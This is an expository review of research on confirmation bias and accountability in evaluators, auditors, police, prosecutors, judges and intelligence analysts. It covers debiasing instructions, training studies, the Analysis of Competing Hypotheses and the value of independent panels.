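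The same reasoning applies to product testing. Suppose each system gets a warning score from its tests, and the evaluator rejects any system that scores above a threshold. The scores of safe and faulty systems each follow a bell curve, with the faulty ones one standard deviation higher on average. The table shows the results for 100 safe and 100 faulty systems if the evaluator moves the threshold, and if better tests widen the gap between the averages to two standard deviations.

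| | Faulty systems approved | Safe systems rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold halfway between the averages | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Lower threshold, after blame for approving a faulty system | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| Higher threshold, after blame for rejecting a safe one | 69 | 7 | 76 |
| Better tests, threshold halfway | 16 | 16 | 32 |

After a scandal over a faulty system, an evaluator who becomes much more cautious approves only 7 faulty systems instead of 31. The evaluator is no better at telling safe systems from faulty ones, and total errors have risen from 62 to 76. But an organisation that counts only failures after approval would mistake the change for a large gain in skill.

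The extra caution may still be the right policy. If approving a faulty system does ten times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, the caution reduces the harm done by errors from 341 units to 139. Tetlock and Mellers accept that bringing analysts' thresholds into line with what the organisation wants can be valuable, but they object to confusing this with better analysis.

Blame can also push the threshold back and forth. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to predict the September 11 attacks, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this alternation accountability ping-pong. An agency that moves its threshold after each scandal will keep making errors, and the next scandal will probably be over the opposite error.

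Accountability can reduce errors overall only if it changes what information evaluators gather or how they use it. Early notice seems to have done this in Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment, where it made predictions more accurate. The tournament results are harder to interpret this way, because a Brier score can improve through better calibration alone. To find out whether its evaluators have become more skilled, an organisation needs to know how many safe systems they reject as well as how many faulty ones they approve. It could test them on a mix of systems with known faults and systems it has good reason to think are sound.

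Supervisors can unintentionally raise the level of suspicion at which auditors investigate. Brazel and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that audit supervisors marked down auditors whose scepticism was justified but uncovered no misstatement. If one suspicious entry in ten turns out to be a misstatement, an auditor who rightly investigates all of them will find nothing nine times out of ten. An auditor who expects a worse rating each time they find nothing has a reason to investigate fewer entries, and may miss more misstatements as a result. This pressure comes from inside the audit firm and would exist even if the client did not pay the fee.

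These supervisors were supposed to value scepticism. A firm can therefore believe it judges its auditors on their method while its supervisors are partly judging them on the result. Telling supervisors to ignore the result may not help much, since Kennedy found that people have trouble disregarding what they know even when they have to justify their judgments. A firm could instead have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows what the investigation will find.

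## Tests on criminal investigators, prosecutors and judges

In a criminal trial, the law controls which evidence a judge may consider but has few rules on how much weight to give it. *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) describes the case of Ronald Cotton, an American who went to prison for rape after the victim mistakenly identified him. Cotton had an alibi, but the court did not take proper account of it. Either remedy might have helped. A juror looking for reasons why Cotton could be innocent would soon have come to the alibi, and a juror who expected to have to explain the verdict might have worried that somebody would ask about it.

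For a doctoral thesis, *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, Maegherman used a survey, interviews and a case study to study how judges deal with evidence against guilt. Judges seemed to understand that they should look for it, but they struggled to do so in practice.

### Justifying a verdict or explaining it

Maegherman and colleagues compared the two remedies in an experiment in which 173 people read about a murder case and decided whether the defendant was guilty. Some had to justify their decision, and some had to explain how they had reached it. Others received an instruction based on falsification, which means trying to prove a hypothesis wrong and is very close to considering the opposite. A control group received none of these instructions.

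Justifying a decision and explaining it sound alike but call for different answers. To justify a conviction, a juror could write that the defendant owed the victim money and left fingerprints on the knife. To explain how they reached it, the juror might write that the fingerprints made them suspicious, that an alibi then gave them doubts, and that they dismissed the alibi because it came from the defendant's brother. The juror can leave the alibi out of the justification because it doesn't support the conviction, but it is much harder to leave out of an honest account of how they decided.

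People who explained or tried to falsify used more exonerating evidence, but people who justified did not. The groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they thought the defendant was. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people who used more of this evidence were more likely to acquit.

These results are hard to reconcile if using exonerating evidence causes people to acquit, because the groups that used more of it should then have found the defendant less guilty. It seems more likely that people mostly mentioned the alibi because they had already decided to acquit and it supported their verdict. If so, the instructions changed what people wrote about their decision more than how they made it.

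A small effect on guilt ratings is still possible. With about 43 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was around 0.6 standard deviations or more. An unchanged rating also doesn't prove that an instruction failed, because a juror can consider the alibi carefully and still reasonably convict if the evidence against the defendant is strong. The researchers measured which evidence people used and how guilty they thought the defendant was, but neither measure shows whether a verdict was right.

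Explaining verdicts may be useful even if it doesn't change them. An appeal court can check whether a judge had a good reason for dismissing an alibi only if the judge states that reason.

### The first suspect in a police file

In an experiment by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth, people read a police file and said halfway through who they thought the murderer was. Almost everyone named the obvious suspect. According to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a stronger suspect appeared in the second half of the file, but people still tended to suspect the first one.

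In a second experiment, O'Brien and Ellsworth asked people to write down why their suspect might be innocent, and this reduced the bias. Lenz and colleagues report that coming up with other hypotheses, such as further suspects, did not reduce it. They cite an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations from this work.

Listing more suspects did not help, even though people in Hirt and Markman's experiments lost their bias after considering almost any plausible alternative. Hirt and Markman had people explain how the alternative could come about, whereas someone can add an ex-girlfriend and a business partner to a list of suspects without thinking about how either might have committed the murder. Adding names also doesn't require re-examining the case against the first suspect. Someone who has to say why that suspect might be innocent must look at the case, and may notice that the only eyewitness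 was unsure.

Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023), in *Have you considered the opposite?*, argue that police officers may forget the presumption of innocence unless someone turns it into a definite method. In an experiment with 100 sworn officers, they asked some to consider the opposite, gave the rest no further instruction, and looked at the alternative hypotheses the officers formulated. They describe the result as a promising debiasing effect.

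The experiment suggests that working police officers can follow the instruction and that it broadens their thinking, but it did not measure whether they solved the case. People in O'Brien and Ellsworth's experiment could produce alternatives and remain as biased as before, so an officer who lists other explanations may still concentrate on the original suspect.

Another weakness is that the comparison group received no instruction, not even the request to be fair that Lord and colleagues used, so some of the benefit could have come simply from asking officers to think again.

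### A case with a known answer

Lenz and colleagues used a real case of wrongful conviction. In June 2000, a man attacked two children in a park in the Dutch city of Schiedam and killed one of them. The police focused on Kees B, who had previously made sexual advances to a boy in the same park. A court convicted him, although he did not match the surviving child's description. Years later another man confessed, and DNA evidence confirmed his guilt.

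Lenz and colleagues gave a version of the case to 293 German police officers, most of them still in training. It included Kees B's confession but cast some suspicion on the surviving child, a 12-year-old boy. Half the officers named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against him. The other half outlined two possible accounts of what had happened. The researchers expected this to keep them from focusing on one suspect.

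Everyone then read that Kees B could not have reached the park before 17:27. The crime was over by 17:34, so he would have had at most seven minutes to find the children, lead them into the bushes, attack them and escape. Some officers listed ways this new evidence supported their earlier answer, and others listed ways it contradicted that answer. Finally, they all proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated how certain they were of Kees B's guilt, from 0 to 100. Because he was innocent, lower ratings were more accurate.

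| Average rating of Kees B's guilt | Listed support | Listed contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Named a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Outlined two accounts | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Neither instruction made the ratings more accurate. The data were between six and seven times as likely if an instruction had no effect as if it had the kind of effect Lenz and colleagues had specified in advance in their statistical model. They also cite other experiments in which similar methods failed to change final judgments about guilt or about whether a witness's statement was reliable.

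The instructions did seem to affect the investigative steps officers proposed. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that would test an assumption, such as asking Kees B's colleagues whether he had left work as soon as he clocked out. Those who had outlined two accounts proposed more steps aimed at finding out what had happened, and fewer aimed at a particular person. These steps might eventually lead to a more accurate judgment, since the colleagues' answers could clear Kees B, but the experiment ended before officers could learn anything from them.

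One objection is that officers were just continuing the task they had been given. Lenz and colleagues reply that each instruction also increased the kind of step that the other instruction was meant to encourage. This only partly answers the objection, because the two kinds of step overlap. Checking a timeline, for example, can both establish what happened and test an assumption. The two coders who classified the steps agreed only 56% of the time on whether a step was meant to confirm an assumption or to test it.

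The effects on next steps also weakened when the researchers analyzed only the 237 officers who had clearly followed their instructions. If the instructions work, they should work best on the people who follow them. This analysis is less reliable than the main one, though, because officers who follow instructions closely may differ from the rest in other ways.

A more serious problem is that many officers may never have had the bias that the instructions were meant to remove. Of the 159 who clearly named a most likely suspect, more chose the 12-year-old boy than Kees B. For an officer who suspected the boy, arguing against their own view could make Kees B look more guilty. The same instruction might therefore have lowered some ratings of Kees B and raised others, leaving the average unchanged. This would fit the German election study, where arguing helped only if it went against the bias.

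The experiment is good evidence that a brief instruction does not reliably make officers more accurate about a case like this one, but weaker evidence about officers who have already settled on the wrong man. To test whether an instruction helps those officers, researchers would need to ask officers whom they suspect and compare the instructions among those who name the innocent suspect.

Officers with experience in the criminal investigation office, which handles serious crimes, rated Kees B about nine points more guilty than other officers did. Lenz and colleagues suggest that these officers' working environment may reinforce biased reasoning. Alternatively, the officers may have given more weight to his confession because most confessions they see are true. The researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test, but it does not support the idea that experienced detectives need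 the remedies less.

### Judging people on how persuasive they are

Investigators often have to convince others of their conclusions. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) tested whether expecting to persuade an audience changes how people read a case. In its two experiments, 123 and 96 people, not chosen for legal experience, read a detailed file on a murder.

The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him some months before, he had no alibi, and a shop assistant hesitantly identified him as a man who had bought cigarettes nearby 15 minutes before the shooting. Later the police found an unregistered gun of the right calibre in his apartment. But they also learned the shooting had probably happened an hour later than they had thought, so the shop assistant's identification mattered much less and other people's alibis no longer covered the time of the shooting. The victim's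 nephew also turned out to have a gambling problem and stood to inherit half of a large fortune.

Before reading the file, some people learned that they would record a short argument for their view of the case, which other participants would rate for persuasiveness. Others expected an interview in which the experimenter would compare their methods with those of a police consultant (process accountability) or their conclusions with what had really happened (outcome accountability). Control groups only read the file and answered the questions.

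O'Brien measured how far people leaned towards suspecting Briggs, so she did not need a correct solution. For instance, they chose the three most promising lines of investigation from a list of 25, eight of which concerned him. Before and after reading the file, they also said how far they agreed with general statements, such as that a witness who picks someone out of a line-up within a few days is probably right.

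In the first experiment, people who expected to persuade others interpreted ambiguous evidence as more consistent with Briggs's guilt than the control group did, and suggested more lines of investigation into him. Their general opinions also shifted to fit the case against him. The second experiment showed the same pattern on fewer measures, including the lines of investigation.

Choosing to investigate Briggs further is not necessarily biased, since a positive test can also refute a hypothesis. The change in general opinions is harder to defend, because whether line-up witnesses are usually right does not depend on whether Briggs is guilty, and the file gave people little new information about line-ups in general.

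These results also show that early notice is not enough to make accountability helpful. Participants knew before they opened the file that they would have to present their conclusion, and they knew nothing about the views of the people who would rate it. Both conditions favour self-criticism in Tetlock's model. But O'Brien's audience was going to rate persuasiveness, not accuracy, and a five-minute speech can be more convincing if it doesn't mention the nephew.

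However, the bias may have come from composing an argument rather than from accountability, because only the persuasion group had to compose one. O'Brien cites an experiment by Zajonc in which people who expected to pass information on organised it in a simpler and more polarised way than people who expected to receive more. Composing the argument might therefore have had the same effect even if nobody was going to rate it. To separate this effect from that of accountability, an experiment would need a group that prepares an argument and then throws it away.

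Neither process accountability nor outcome accountability made a difference in either experiment. O'Brien suggests that the interview, with an undergraduate research assistant, was too unthreatening to make people feel accountable. In the first experiment, almost a third of those who were supposed to expect an interview said they had not, but excluding them did not change the results. In the second, she offered a $50 gift certificate to whoever did best, and almost everyone expected the interview, but accountability still had no effect.

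She also points out that people with no training in investigation may not know what a good method is. Like the students who predicted Robert's grades, they can work harder without knowing where to look. Process accountability might help trained detectives more. The groups were also small, with about 31 people each in the first experiment and 20 in the second, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

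### Why prosecutors may be especially vulnerable

O'Brien's experiments support a broader argument about American prosecutors, whose duty to try to convict offenders can conflict with their duty to be fair to defendants, for example by giving the defence any important evidence that the defendant may be innocent. At trial, a one-sided view of the case does little harm and may even help, since listeners can find one-sided arguments more persuasive. It becomes dangerous when the same prosecutor has to judge whether a witness's doubts are important enough to disclose.

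O'Brien argues that the way prosecutors are held accountable makes this harder. A prosecutor who files charges has publicly committed to the view that the defendant is guilty. After that, success means persuading a jury, a judge or a defendant considering a guilty plea. Ruling out an innocent suspect is part of the job, but an investigation that ended that way would probably look like a failure.

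Prosecutors also rarely get the kind of feedback that helped van Brussel's students, unless something like a DNA test later settles whether they were right. A conviction counts as a success on the prosecutor's record even if the defendant was innocent, and an acquittal may mean only that the evidence fell short of proof.

Defence lawyers also argue one side, but O'Brien thinks their position is psychologically easier. A defence lawyer who believes a client is guilty can still argue for acquittal, because everyone understands that this is the job. A prosecutor who doubts a defendant's guilt arguably should not continue the case. The prosecutor has to explain the doubts away to continue with a clear conscience.

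Her example is the Central Park jogger case. In 1989, five teenagers confessed to raping and beating a woman in New York but soon retracted their confessions, saying the police had coerced them. A jury convicted all five, although the semen recovered seemed to come from one man and did not link any of them to the attack. In 2002, another man confessed and his DNA matched. The lead prosecutor, Linda Fairstein, remained certain that the five were guilty and suggested that he had finished an attack they had started, although none of their confessions mentioned a sixth attacker.

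O'Brien acknowledges that one case can't show what caused a particular prosecutor's reaction. Fairstein had defended her conclusion in public for years, so ordinary reluctance to admit a terrible mistake might explain her reaction even if accountability hadn't affected how she first read the evidence.

The larger gap in O'Brien's argument is that she did not test any prosecutors. Experience might protect them from confirmation bias, since they know from many cases how often an obvious suspect turns out to be innocent. She replies that other professionals, including doctors and bank managers, also show the bias, and that experts who recognise a familiar pattern may be less likely than beginners to think of alternatives. Christensen and Moynihan found that elected politicians relied more on their existing attitudes when they had to justify themselves. This supports her, because politicians,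 like prosecutors, hold public positions and have to win people over. But it is still unknown whether prosecutors react as her participants did.

O'Brien doubts that cross-examination, the usual safeguard, works as process accountability, even though a defence lawyer can ask detectives why they never followed up a lead. The lawyer has to know the lead existed, many cases never reach trial, and both sides are trying to win. A detective preparing for hostile questions has a reason to build a better defence of the investigation, and by then it may be too late to investigate anyone else.

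### Confessions on film

Jurors and judges can also make errors that careful thinking does not correct. Police usually film interrogations with the camera pointing at the suspect. In earlier research, Lassiter and others found that people who watched such films judged confessions more voluntary than did people who saw the suspect and the detective equally well, read a transcript or listened to an audio recording. *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, 2001) tested whether accountability would remove this bias.

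The 63 participants, all undergraduates, watched a re-enactment of the interrogation of Bradley Page, a college student convicted of killing his girlfriend. Detectives had falsely told Page that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon and asked him to imagine how he might have killed her. He took back the resulting statement as soon as he learned that the police considered it a confession.

About half of the students expected to explain their judgment to a local judge. They had watched him on video, in his robes, explaining how to decide whether a confession is voluntary, and the experimenter had made an appointment for each of them. The other half believed that their answers would be anonymous. The table shows how many students in each group judged the confession voluntary.

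| | Camera on the suspect | Camera on both |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 76% | 43% |
| Accountable | 73% | 41% |

Accountability changed how the students thought. Those who expected to meet the judge named an average of 4.3 important aspects of the confession, compared with 2.8 for the other students, and connected them in more complex ways. But the camera angle affected their verdicts just as much as the other students'. On a more detailed rating scale, the effect of the angle was about a third smaller among accountable students. That reduction was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a partial benefit.

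Many experts believe the police coerced Page's confession, and if so, most of the students who saw only the suspect were wrong. But the bias is clear either way, because the position of a camera can't change how much pressure the detectives put on Page.

This bias does not depend on a prior belief, so the result is only indirect evidence about confirmation bias. It is closer to Kennedy's data-related biases, because a juror who thinks harder about the film still sees it from the same angle and can't know how it would have looked from another. Lassiter and colleagues report that warning people about the bias did not remove it either, probably because people can't tell how much to correct for it.

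The effect of camera angle may be large enough to decide a trial. In a longer simulation that Lassiter and colleagues describe, nonstudent adults saw the confession along with the other case evidence. Pointing the camera at the suspect alone, instead of at both the suspect and the interrogator, raised the conviction rate from 15% to 31%.

Lassiter and colleagues therefore recommend changing the film instead of trying to correct the viewer. New Zealand officials had already decided in the early 1990s, after reading the first study of the bias, that police should film interrogations from the side, with both the officer and the suspect in view.

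## Training and structured procedures for analysts

Some organisations train analysts to look for contrary evidence out of habit, so that they don't need reminders to consider the opposite. Others change the materials, giving analysts a form with a space for contrary evidence, which should work even for those who never acquire the habit.

*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) describes four levels of training that Fischhoff proposed: telling people about biases, explaining how the biases may affect them, giving each person feedback on their own answers, and training them extensively over a long period. The last two cost an organisation much more than the first two.

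### Forty minutes with risk analysts

Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested a short training session that relied mainly on explanation. They ran it in autumn 2022 at a conference for analysts who had just completed a European country's national risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and impact of dangers such as floods and pandemics. Seventy-one analysts took part, and 56 of them gave valid answers both before and after the training. Those 56 made up more than half of all such analysts in the country. They also gave the same training to 118 master's students on risk-related courses.

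The session took about 40 minutes. It began with a 15-minute lecture on biases, then the group worked through Carter Racing, a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In the case, a racing team has to decide whether to race despite the risk of engine failure, and the evidence for withdrawing is easy to miss.

The researchers measured bias with two kinds of question. In the first, analysts choose which cases to check to test a rule. If the rule is "every power plant on the coast has a flood wall", they should check the coastal plants and the plants without a wall. Checking plants with a wall is pointless, because the rule allows inland plants to have one too. In the second, analysts look for the cause of an outcome. If a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, they should test whether the honey was responsible by leaving it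 out next time and keeping everything else the same. Someone looking for confirmation would keep the honey and change another ingredient.

Both groups gave fewer biased answers after the session. The test statistics imply an average fall of about a third of a standard deviation. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, even on questions unrelated to risk, and neither age nor previous knowledge of biases explained the gap. Even after the training, analysts gave the biased answer at least 35% of the time, and students at least 45%.

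The experiment had no untrained group. Comparing students with experts doesn't show what either group would have scored without the training. People may have learned from the first questionnaire, which gave them up to 40 minutes of practice on the same kinds of problem. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* makes this objection to an earlier experiment with a similar design. Heerma van Voss and colleagues used two sets of questions and reversed their order for half of the participants, so the improvement can't have come from an easier second set. But it could still have come from practice, and the lecture had also told everyone what the second questionnaire was likely to be about. A group that answered both questionnaires with an unrelated lecture in between would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the training.

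The lack of an untrained group also weakens the finding that people who started out more biased improved more. People who do badly on a test partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time, even without training.

Even if the training caused the whole fall, the benefit might not carry over to analysts' actual work. People's bias scores on the risk questions only weakly predicted their scores on the general ones (the correlation was 0.19), probably in part because the risk questions did not measure bias very reliably.

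The session also slightly reduced the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. But people whose blind spot shrank were no more likely than the other participants to show less confirmation bias afterwards. A manager therefore shouldn't assume that an analyst who has become more willing to admit bias has become less biased.

### A test that nobody announced

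A better experiment would compare trained people with untrained ones on a task they don't connect with the training. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) nearly did this with graduate business students at HEC Paris.

The students volunteered to play a video game in which they searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias. After each episode, experts explained the bias, and the students saw how biased their own decisions had been and practised on new problems. They played for 80 to 100 minutes.

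In one of their ordinary courses, the students also had to solve the Carter Racing case. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. The first graph looks inconclusive by itself, but comparing it with the second shows that the engine is almost certain to fail in weather as cold as on race day, so the team should withdraw. Different staff ran the game and the course, and nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected.

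In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had played the game before they reached the case made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. This amounts to one extra correct decision for every seven or eight students trained. The printed abstract gives the reduction in wrong choices as 29%, but a fall from 72.2% to 58.8% is a reduction of 19%, which is the figure in the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website.

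The researchers did not assign students to these groups at random or register their analysis in advance. Students picked their own training session from dates spread over 20 days, and those who picked an early date may be more careful. Trained students did score slightly higher (2.44 vs. 2.18) on a three-question test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, although the game itself might have raised their scores.

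Sellier and colleagues checked for such differences in two ways. First, they adjusted for this test, grades and several other characteristics, and the effect remained. Second, they looked only at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. Among them, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained ones chose to race.

The second check is more convincing, partly because it addresses a problem that the adjustments don't. The students came from three degree programmes, and each programme set the case in its own course. If a class took the case after all the training sessions had finished, nearly everyone in it would have been trained, so a difference between classes could look like an effect of training. Restricting the comparison to a few days excludes such classes.

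It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Among students who had played at least 43 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues point out that this was not significantly more than the 56.8% among those who had played within the previous 11 days. However, it was also not significantly less than the 72.2% among untrained students. With only 57 students in the late group, the data are about as consistent with a lasting effect as with a fading one.

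It is also unclear what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained ones (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but they did not write significantly more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They also paid no more attention to temperature, which the right answer depends on. The temperature measure is crude, however, because it did not separate students who understood the effect of temperature from those who misread it.

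The game may only have made students warier of risk, which would have led more of them to withdraw whether or not they understood the graphs. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for students' confidence in their decisions. The effect of training remained, but students can be confident in a cautious choice. A better check would add a second case in which the evidence favoured racing, because wary students would withdraw from both races and less biased students only from the first. Without such a case, the result could reflect a lower threshold for withdrawing, just as an evaluator may reject more systems of every kind after a scandal.

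*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review of debiasing research, raises the separate concern that students may have learned only a limited "trick" for testing hypotheses. The game's exercises dealt with choosing a good test, and an analyst who has mastered that may still dismiss an unwelcome report.

### The average effect of teaching

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), the review that favoured practice with feedback over explanation, covered 54 randomised trials with students (the university's announcement said 53). In the 41 studies usable for the main comparison, teaching reduced bias by an average of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

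The g stands for Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size:

g ≈ (average score with teaching − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average taught student scores higher than about 60% of untaught students. A randomly chosen taught student would outscore a randomly chosen untaught student about 57% of the time. If half of untaught students made the error on a problem, about 40% of taught students still would. Across the confidence interval, that last figure would range from 35% to 44%.

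The average covers many biases, and confirmation bias seems to be one of the hardest to change. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' blog post about the review, says that it "proved almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand the bias and still look for information that agreed with them. Overconfidence responded better, and educational games worked better than lectures.

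This is hard to reconcile with the improvements among the risk analysts and the business students. The review deserves more weight on whether teaching works in general, because all its trials were randomised, while neither of those experiments randomly assigned people to training or no training. But choosing a better test in a puzzle may be easier to teach than reading an article one disagrees with open-mindedly. Van Brussel and colleagues also found that students taught to consider the opposite improved on problems like those they had practised, if they got feedback.

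Even the average of 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated the risk of bias from each trial's methods as high or unclear. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises because journals are less likely to publish trials that find no effect.

The reviewers also question whether students can use what they learned outside the classroom. The evidence that the effects of training can last comes from a few individual studies, mostly of other biases or of much longer courses. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* tested a lesson for high-school students on causal illusions, in which people believe that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Six months later, the students still showed a benefit on a task that differed from the original in setting and content.

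Bishop and colleagues report much larger effects from a semester-long college class in critical thinking. The class reduced some biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least 16 months. At that size, the average student who took the class would do better than about 79% of those who did not. An organisation that can give its analysts only 40 minutes of training has no reason to expect effects this large.

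### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

A form could help analysts who have forgotten their training or never had any. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. The analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, taking into account how credible the evidence is. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies counts as the most likely.

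Suppose an analyst has to work out why a neighbouring country has moved troops to the border. The troops may be preparing an attack or carrying out an exercise.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks have arrived at the border | Consistent | Consistent |
| Army radio traffic has increased | Consistent | Consistent |
| A general has made a hostile speech | Consistent | No bearing |
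| State newspapers are demanding the return of a border province | Consistent | No bearing |
| The troops have new maps of roads across the border | Consistent | No bearing |
| Soldiers' leave begins as usual next week | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The units have fuel for only two days | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Total consistent** | **5** | **4** |
| **Total inconsistent** | **2** | **0** |

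An analyst who counts only supporting evidence will conclude that an attack is coming, because five items support an attack and four support an exercise. Under ACH, the exercise is more likely, because nothing in the table is inconsistent with it. The tanks and the radio traffic, which might have seemed the most alarming evidence, fit both hypotheses and so don't help to decide between them.

Heuer based ACH's focus on inconsistent evidence on Karl Popper's principle of falsification. Dhami and colleagues cite Mandel's objection that ACH misapplies this principle. Evidence that is inconsistent with a hypothesis rarely disproves it. An army with soldiers on leave and little fuel, for instance, might still be planning an attack, since it could cancel leave tomorrow or bring more fuel by train. An analyst who counts only inconsistencies also ignores any information the supporting evidence provides.

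Likelihood ratios show how much this can matter. Suppose that the speech, the newspaper campaign and the maps are each twice as likely if an attack is coming, and that the normal leave and the shortage of fuel are each half as likely. The tanks and the radio traffic have a ratio of 1. If the analyst starts at even odds and the items are independent, the odds of an attack are:

2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 2

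So an attack is twice as likely as an exercise, although ACH gives the opposite answer. The form led to the wrong answer because "no bearing" did not record that hostile speeches are more common before attacks than before exercises.

The table also makes it easy to overlook connections between pieces of evidence, since the analyst considers them one row at a time. If the government ordered both the speech and the newspaper campaign, they count as one piece of evidence. One of the twos then drops out of the calculation, and the odds fall to even.

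### Trials of the matrix

Intelligence agencies adopted analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) before anyone had tested it much. Dhami, Mandel and others reported a randomised trial of it in two papers in 2018 and 2019. Half of the 50 intelligence analysts learned ACH, and then all 50 evaluated four hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence.

The analysts who had learned ACH were no more accurate than the others, and by some measures were less accurate. Their probability estimates were also less coherent. ACH seemed to make analysts worse at following the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of four hypotheses should add up to 100% if exactly one of them must be true.

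These results may be better evidence about the training than about the table. Eighty percent of the untrained analysts rearranged the evidence into a similar table without being told to, so the trial did not really compare analysts with and without a table. Most of the analysts trained in ACH also ignored its central rule and took supporting evidence into account. They may have been right to, given the rule's weaknesses, but as a result the trial can't show what would happen if analysts followed ACH strictly.

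Dhami and colleagues also describe a 2020 trial in which Maegherman and others gave 191 law students a case against a suspect. Some learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), while the rest only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could count against the suspect's guilt, and they did not differ in how guilty they thought the suspect was. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH said they had used the table. The table can't correct a bias if analysts don't use it, so an organisation that introduces one should check whether they do.

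The layout of the table may be part of the problem. In their own first study, Dhami and colleagues randomly gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in one of three formats. The researchers had already marked each of the 12 pieces of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. As in the example of the troops, one hypothesis had more evidence in its favour, but taking the inconsistent evidence into account favoured the other.

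| Format | Chose the hypothesis with more support |
|---|---|
| Standard ACH table (hypotheses in columns) | 62% |
| Table with hypotheses in rows | 39% |
| Paragraph of text for each hypothesis | 67% |

The standard table did not do reliably better than plain text, but swapping its rows and columns helped substantially. Dhami and colleagues suggest that this lets a reader see all the evidence about one hypothesis along a row, whereas the standard table makes people switch between hypotheses with each new item. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paragraphs also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and had the worst result. Perhaps people need both evidence grouped by hypothesis and a grid, which makes the word "inconsistent" easy to spot.

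This result comes from a single problem with two hypotheses, so it is not enough on its own to justify an agency redesigning its forms. The experiment also tested only the last step of an analysis. Participants did not have to find the evidence or decide what it meant, and they had no reason to favour either hypothesis at the start. An analyst already convinced that an attack is coming could mark the shortage of fuel as "consistent", reasoning that the army expects a quick victory, and no arrangement of rows and columns would reveal the mistake. None of the formats made participants more sensitive to how credible the evidence was.

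Working analysts may also need the form less than its designer assumed. In their second study, Dhami and colleagues gave the standard table to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis. The remaining 15% relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends.

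The researchers then changed the credibility of some of the evidence in a way that should have reversed the conclusion. Of the analysts who balanced the evidence, 98% changed their answer, compared with 73% of those who relied on supporting evidence and 33% of those who relied on inconsistent evidence. The last group had only nine people, so its figure is very uncertain. Even so, analysts who already balance the evidence might become less responsive to the quality of their sources if they learned to follow ACH strictly. An agency could give new analysts a few problems of this kind before any training, and then teach only those who overlook one side of the evidence.

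## Whether evaluators become more independent

Training, forms and instructions work on one evaluator at a time, but organisations rarely rely on only one. A hospital may ask five testers to judge a new system, hoping that the others will catch any mistake one of them makes. This works only if the testers make different mistakes, which a remedy for bias does not guarantee.

### What a panel is worth

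Suppose that each of n evaluators estimates a number, such as the percentage chance that a system will fail, and that the organisation averages their estimates. Nobody leans consistently high or low, and each evaluator's errors have a variance (the average squared error) of σ². The errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of r. This is 0 if one person's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone always makes the same mistakes. The variance of the average is then:

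σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If errors were unrelated, a panel of m evaluators would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent evaluators that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five evaluators are worth 3.6 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, but only 1.7 if it is 0.5. At 0.5, adding people hardly helps, since twenty evaluators are worth 1.9 and no panel is worth more than 2.

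If two evaluators each get 10% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second is wrong in 55% of the cases where the first is wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be 10%.

How often evaluators agree is a poor guide to r. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on 82% of cases, nearly always because both are right. To estimate r, an organisation needs cases with known answers, so that it can count how often its evaluators are wrong on the same cases.

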